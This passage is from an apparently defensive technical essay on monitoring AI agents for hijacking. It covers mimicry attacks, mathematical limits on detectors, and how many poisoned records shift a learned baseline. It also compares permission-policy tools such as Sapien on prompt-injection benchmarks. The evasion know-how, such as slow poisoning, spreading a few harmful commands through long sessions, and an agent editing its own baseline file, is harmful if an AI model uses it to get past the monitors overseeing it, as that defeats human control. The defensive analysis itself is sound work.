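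The third premise overstates the power of many attackers. Someone who plants instructions in a web page controls some of the text that the agent reads, but usually can't inspect the company's baseline or choose exactly which commands the model will run. The attacker's goal also limits their options. To steal data, they have to get it to a place they can read, and the company's approved destinations may not include one.

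Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its current baseline, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. They also note that someone who can observe the same application can collect much the same normal data. A company's private agents seem harder to observe than a public web server, but anyone can guess that a coding agent runs tests. Limiting what the attacker controls is a better defence than trying to keep this information from them.

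Those limits help only if the detector uses features that the attacker can't set. One of the models that Abbasi and colleagues tested relied heavily on a feature that the attacker sets. When the researchers changed that feature in every attack, the model's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the changed attacks would still have worked. Even so, a company should check who sets each feature's value and give more weight to features that its own software looks up, such as the owner of a destination.

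### A limit on every detector

How much a detector can achieve against mimicry depends on how different harmful and normal activity are in the features it uses. The total variation distance measures this difference. If *P* gives the probability of each possible observation in harmful activity and *Q* gives it in normal activity, then

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

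The maximum is over all sets *A* of observations, and the sum is over all individual observations *x*. The distance is 0 if the two kinds of activity look identical and 1 if no observation can come from both.

Suppose the detector uses only the kind of command, and a hijacked agent almost keeps to the company's usual mix.

| Kind of command | Share of normal commands | Share of the hijacked agent's commands | Difference in percentage points |
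|---|---|---|---|
| Test and build runs | 50% | 47% | −3 |
| Version control | 30% | 28% | −2 |
| File reads and edits | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| Deployments | 1.9% | 4.9% | +3 |
| Backups | 0.1% | 2.1% | +2 |

Ignoring the signs, the differences add up to 10 points, and half of that is a distance of 0.05.

Any detector that uses only these features raises an alarm for some set of observations. Its detection rate is the probability of that set in harmful activity, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set in normal activity. By definition, these two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which studies how agents monitor their own failures, states the result for any alarm based on a representation of an agent's history:

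detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV(*P*, *Q*)

With a distance of 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of the hijacked agent's commands. Even at that limit, if one command in 10,000 were harmful, only 0.06% of flagged commands would be harmful. If the distance were zero, the detection rate would equal the false-positive rate, so the company could do as well by flagging commands at random.

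*Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result showing that the limit can be reached. The smallest possible sum of the miss rate and the false-positive rate is exactly 1 minus the distance. In the example, a detector that flags every deployment and backup reaches the limit, with a detection rate of 7% and a false-positive rate of 2%. But the company may not be able to reach the limit at the false-positive rate it wants. To keep that rate at 1%, it could flag every backup and a random 47% of deployments, which would catch 4.4% of the harmful commands. No other rule based on the kind of command would catch more at that false-positive rate.

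A company can't calculate this distance for real attacks, because it doesn't know how future attackers will behave. A test can only show that the distance was large for the attacks it included. Zavrak's content-based detector caught 76.9% of attacked sessions at a false-positive rate of 10.7%, which suggests a distance of at least 0.66 for those attacks. An attacker who studied the company's routines might produce a much smaller distance.

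### What richer features can add

Adding a feature can raise the limit a great deal and can't lower it, because a detector can ignore the feature. For example, without the host, a backup to an attacker is identical to the company's ordinary backups, so the distance between them is 0. Adding the host raises the distance to 1 if approved backups always go to company storage and the attacker's never do. The host may add nothing if the attacker can read company storage.

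Zavrak tested attacks that nobody had designed to resemble normal activity, and the detection rate depended heavily on how many features an attack disturbed. In the test run where the detector caught only 36.8% of the 57 attacks that changed just the input of tools, it caught 81.8% of the 77 that changed just the output and 86.9% of the 527 that changed both. With so few input-only attacks, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 50%, but even 50% is far below the other two rates.

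The tests of TraceAegis included attacks closer to mimicry, which used a familiar sequence of tools but with the wrong content. TraceAegis was worse at detecting these in the purchasing scenario than in the hospital one. The table shows how many of the 150 purchasing traces of this kind each language model detected, alone and inside TraceAegis.

| Model | Alone | Inside TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
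| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 40 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 | 130 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 69 | 109 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 86 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84 | 130 |

Rules about the content of familiar sequences seem to help, especially with GPT-OSS. But the best versions still missed 20 of the 150 purchasing traces, and the version with Gemma missed more than half. Liu and colleagues created the wrong content by sending requests to the wrong division, such as treating an audit service as equipment. An attacker could choose content that is harder to distinguish from legitimate work.

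The total variation limit describes the best possible detector, but a real detector can get worse when it uses more features. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name from their sequence model in testing, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When they had hidden a random fifth of the names during training, the rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, however many names they hid in testing. A company that adds features to catch mimicry should therefore test how its detector performs when some of those features take values that don't appear in the baseline.

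### How evidence adds up over a trace

A small difference in each command can become a large one over a long session. Suppose network commands make up 10% of an agent's normal commands and 15% of its commands when an attacker controls it. The distance for one command is 0.05, as before. The software counts the network commands in a session and sets its threshold so that it flags about 1% of harmless sessions. If the commands are independent, it achieves these detection rates:

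| Commands in the session | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 100 | About 24% |
| 400 | About 75% |
| 1,000 | About 99% |

Detection improves with more commands because random variation becomes smaller relative to the gap between the expected counts. In 100 commands, the expected counts are 10 and 15, but a normal session often has 13 or 14. In 1,000 commands, they are 100 and 150, and a normal session almost never exceeds 130.

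Two general results describe the speed of this process. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025), a mathematical paper about hidden patterns in networks, uses the rule that the distance for a sequence of independent steps is at most the sum of the distances for the steps. At 0.05 per command, the total distance can't reach 1 in fewer than 20 commands. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, cites the result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, where δ is the distance for one sample. With δ = 0.05, that is about 400 samples, which agrees with the table.

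The evidence grows only if many of the commands differ from normal ones. If an attacker needs only three commands in a session of 400, the rest are genuine work, and the commands are independent, the distance for the whole session is at most 3 × 0.05, or 0.15. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 16% of such sessions. Real commands also depend on each other. An agent fixing a network fault may run dozens of network commands in a row, and treating each one as independent would overstate the evidence.

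*ClawSentry* (2026) describes an agent monitor that counts calls over several periods. By default, it raises the risk level after 10 calls to one tool within five seconds, 20 calls to one tool within a minute, or 60 calls of any kind within a minute. It also counts recent high-risk events, but drops them after 300 seconds in the configuration for benchmarks. Operators can change all of these numbers, but the monitor doesn't learn them from past behaviour. A learned baseline could use the same periods. Slow activity stays below the one-minute limits, so a company would also need daily and weekly totals. These are useful in an audit but come too late to stop a single harmful command.

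### How far accepted records can move a baseline

In baseline poisoning, the attacker shifts the detector's standard of normal behaviour instead of imitating it. Kloft and Laskov analysed how far an attacker can move one of the simplest baselines, the average of *n* past records, by getting *m* new records accepted. Suppose each record is a list of numbers, such as an embedding. The detector accepts a new record if it lies within distance *r* of the current average, then includes it in the average. The attacker can add records but can't change or delete existing ones.

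If the software keeps every record, the first new one moves the average by at most *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by at most *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. In the worst case, every record moves it in the same direction. The total is

*r* × (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *m*)) ≤ *r* ln((*n* + *m*)/*n*)

Each record has less effect than the last because it joins a larger collection. Nelson and Joseph had reached this logarithmic result in 2006.

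With a window of fixed size, the collection doesn't grow, so each new record can move the average by up to *r*/*n*, and *m* records can move it by up to *m* × *r*/*n*. The table shows the smallest number of records that could move an average taken over 1,000 records.

| Distance moved | If the software keeps all records | With a fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,390 | 2,000 |
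| 3*r* | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | 147,414 | 5,000 |

Keeping every past record protects much better against a large shift, but Kloft and Laskov point out that it also makes the average slow to follow legitimate changes in the agent's work. A larger window is a compromise, since doubling *n* doubles the number of records needed for such a shift.

The linear figure is exact if the software removes an average record each time, and holds on average if it removes a random one. Kloft and Laskov also examined a rule that removes the old record closest to the new one. Although this rule preserves variety, the shift in their simulations was still linear, and with enough dimensions it was faster than under the simpler rules. On real web requests, the average moved about half as fast as the linear figure.

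A rare routine has much less protection than a common one because fewer new records are needed to shift its average. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and a harmful command lies 0.3 from the average, so the average has to move by 0.1, half of *r*. If backups have a separate average based on only ten records, an attacker could move it that far with as few as five new records if the software uses a fixed window, or seven if it keeps all records. For a routine with 5,000 records, the attacker would need at least 2,500 or 3,244, respectively.

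These bounds apply to averages, not to lists of known destinations, where a single use can make an address familiar. The bounds also hold only if the attacker cannot edit the baseline. An agent that can write to its own baseline file could immediately make any command look normal, so the company should store the file where the agent has no write access.

### When most records are still legitimate

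The table assumes that every new record comes from the attacker. Genuine records normally keep arriving and pull the average back. Let *ν* be the attacker's share of the new records and *D* the distance that the average has moved, in units of *r*. With a fixed window, an attacker's record moves the average by up to 1/*n*, while a genuine one moves it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when *ν* = (1 − *ν*)*D*, so the expected shift stays below

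*D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*)

This is the ratio of the attacker's records to genuine ones. An attacker who supplies 5% of the records can move the average by only about 0.05*r*, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 0.5*r*, as in the backup example, the attacker has to supply at least a third of the records.

The result assumes that the detector keeps accepting genuine records. If the average moves far enough, some of them fall outside the accepted distance and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. When the false-positive rate exceeds a limit *α*, the software returns to a safe earlier baseline and temporarily stops updating. The bound then becomes

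*D* ≤ (*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*))

With *ν* at 5% and *α* at 1%, this is about 0.06, only slightly more than the bound without rejected records. The cap requires the company to recognise false alarms quickly, so in practice someone has to review a sample of them.

For agents, the bound depends heavily on whose records the baseline contains. A hijacked agent may supply every new record in its own baseline, so *ν* is 1 and the bound gives no protection. If the company combines the records of 20 similar agents that produce equally many records, one hijacked agent supplies 5% of the new records. An attack on a web page or tool that all 20 use would remove this advantage.

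### What protection costs

*AgentGuardian* (2026) proposes a strict form of frozen baseline. The software learns an agent's allowed sequences during a staging phase, then restricts the agent to them. This suits an agent with a fixed workflow, but a coding agent would soon need a sequence that never occurred in staging. Any harmful sequence that got into the staging data would also stay allowed.

If a company uses a frozen copy only to check how far an updating baseline has moved, it can use the bounds to decide how often to compare the two. With a window of 1,000 records, comparing them after every 100 new records ensures that the average has moved by at most 0.1*r* since the last check. But if the reviewer replaces the frozen copy after each small shift, a slow attack can still succeed over several replacements.

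Limiting how fast the baseline can change slows the attacker and the honest agent equally. If the software never lets the average move by more than 0.02*r* a day, an attacker needs at least 50 days to move it by *r*. But if a new project legitimately shifts the agent's work by *r*, the baseline also takes 50 days to catch up, and much of the new work may cause false alarms until then. Returning to a safe baseline has a similar drawback. Someone who keeps causing false alarms could stop the baseline from updating at all, which would be a form of the red herring attack.

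Learning only from reviewed records reduces the attacker's share, as long as the reviewers recognise harmful records. Suppose 5% of the candidate records come from an attacker and reviewers accept all the genuine ones. If they reject 90% of the attacker's records, the expected shift falls from 0.053*r* to 0.005*r*. If they reject only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, it falls only to 0.045*r*. Reviewers might do even worse here, because a record meant to poison the baseline can be harmless on its own. Checking 10,000 records at six minutes each would also take 1,000 hours, so the company would have to learn from a sample and would lose many rare routines.

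Baselines at several levels make poisoning harder if the attacker controls only part of the company's activity. A hijacked agent may have shifted its own baseline but still behave oddly compared with similar agents. This protection is weaker if all the levels must agree before the software raises an alarm, because the attacker then has to poison only one baseline. If any one level can raise the alarm, the attacker has to get past all of them, but the company gets more false alarms.

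These measures protect the baseline but do much less against mimicry, which doesn't need to change it. Hard permission limits work against both kinds of attack because they don't depend on what the agent has done before. ClawSentry applies some of these limits before it computes a combined score. For example, it rates an action as critical if a high-danger tool acts on credentials or system files, and earlier approvals of similar actions can't lower that rating.

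*Sapien* (2026) measures how many attacks such limits can stop. Its software restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. The evaluation assumes that a hijacked agent can make any sequence of calls the policy allows, so the results don't depend on the attacker's skill at imitation. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Sapien blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simpler policy that only listed the tools needed for the user's task blocked 82.7% to 86.8%.

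Attacks were harder to block on Toolathlon, a benchmark where the attacker's goals used tools that the user's task also required. These attacks were the most like mimicry. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% of the 212 attacks, while the list of tools blocked 32.4%.

Some of the misses came from mistakes in the policies. One policy restricted which payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient, and another misnamed a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. An automatic check against the tools' definitions would have found the misnamed parameter. But 82.1% of the misses on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of the action. If the user asks an agent to email a summary to a client, the policy has to allow an email to that client, and a rule about tools and addresses can't detect text the client shouldn't receive. The company could require a person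 to approve every such email, but that would bring back the problem of reviewers who approve almost everything.
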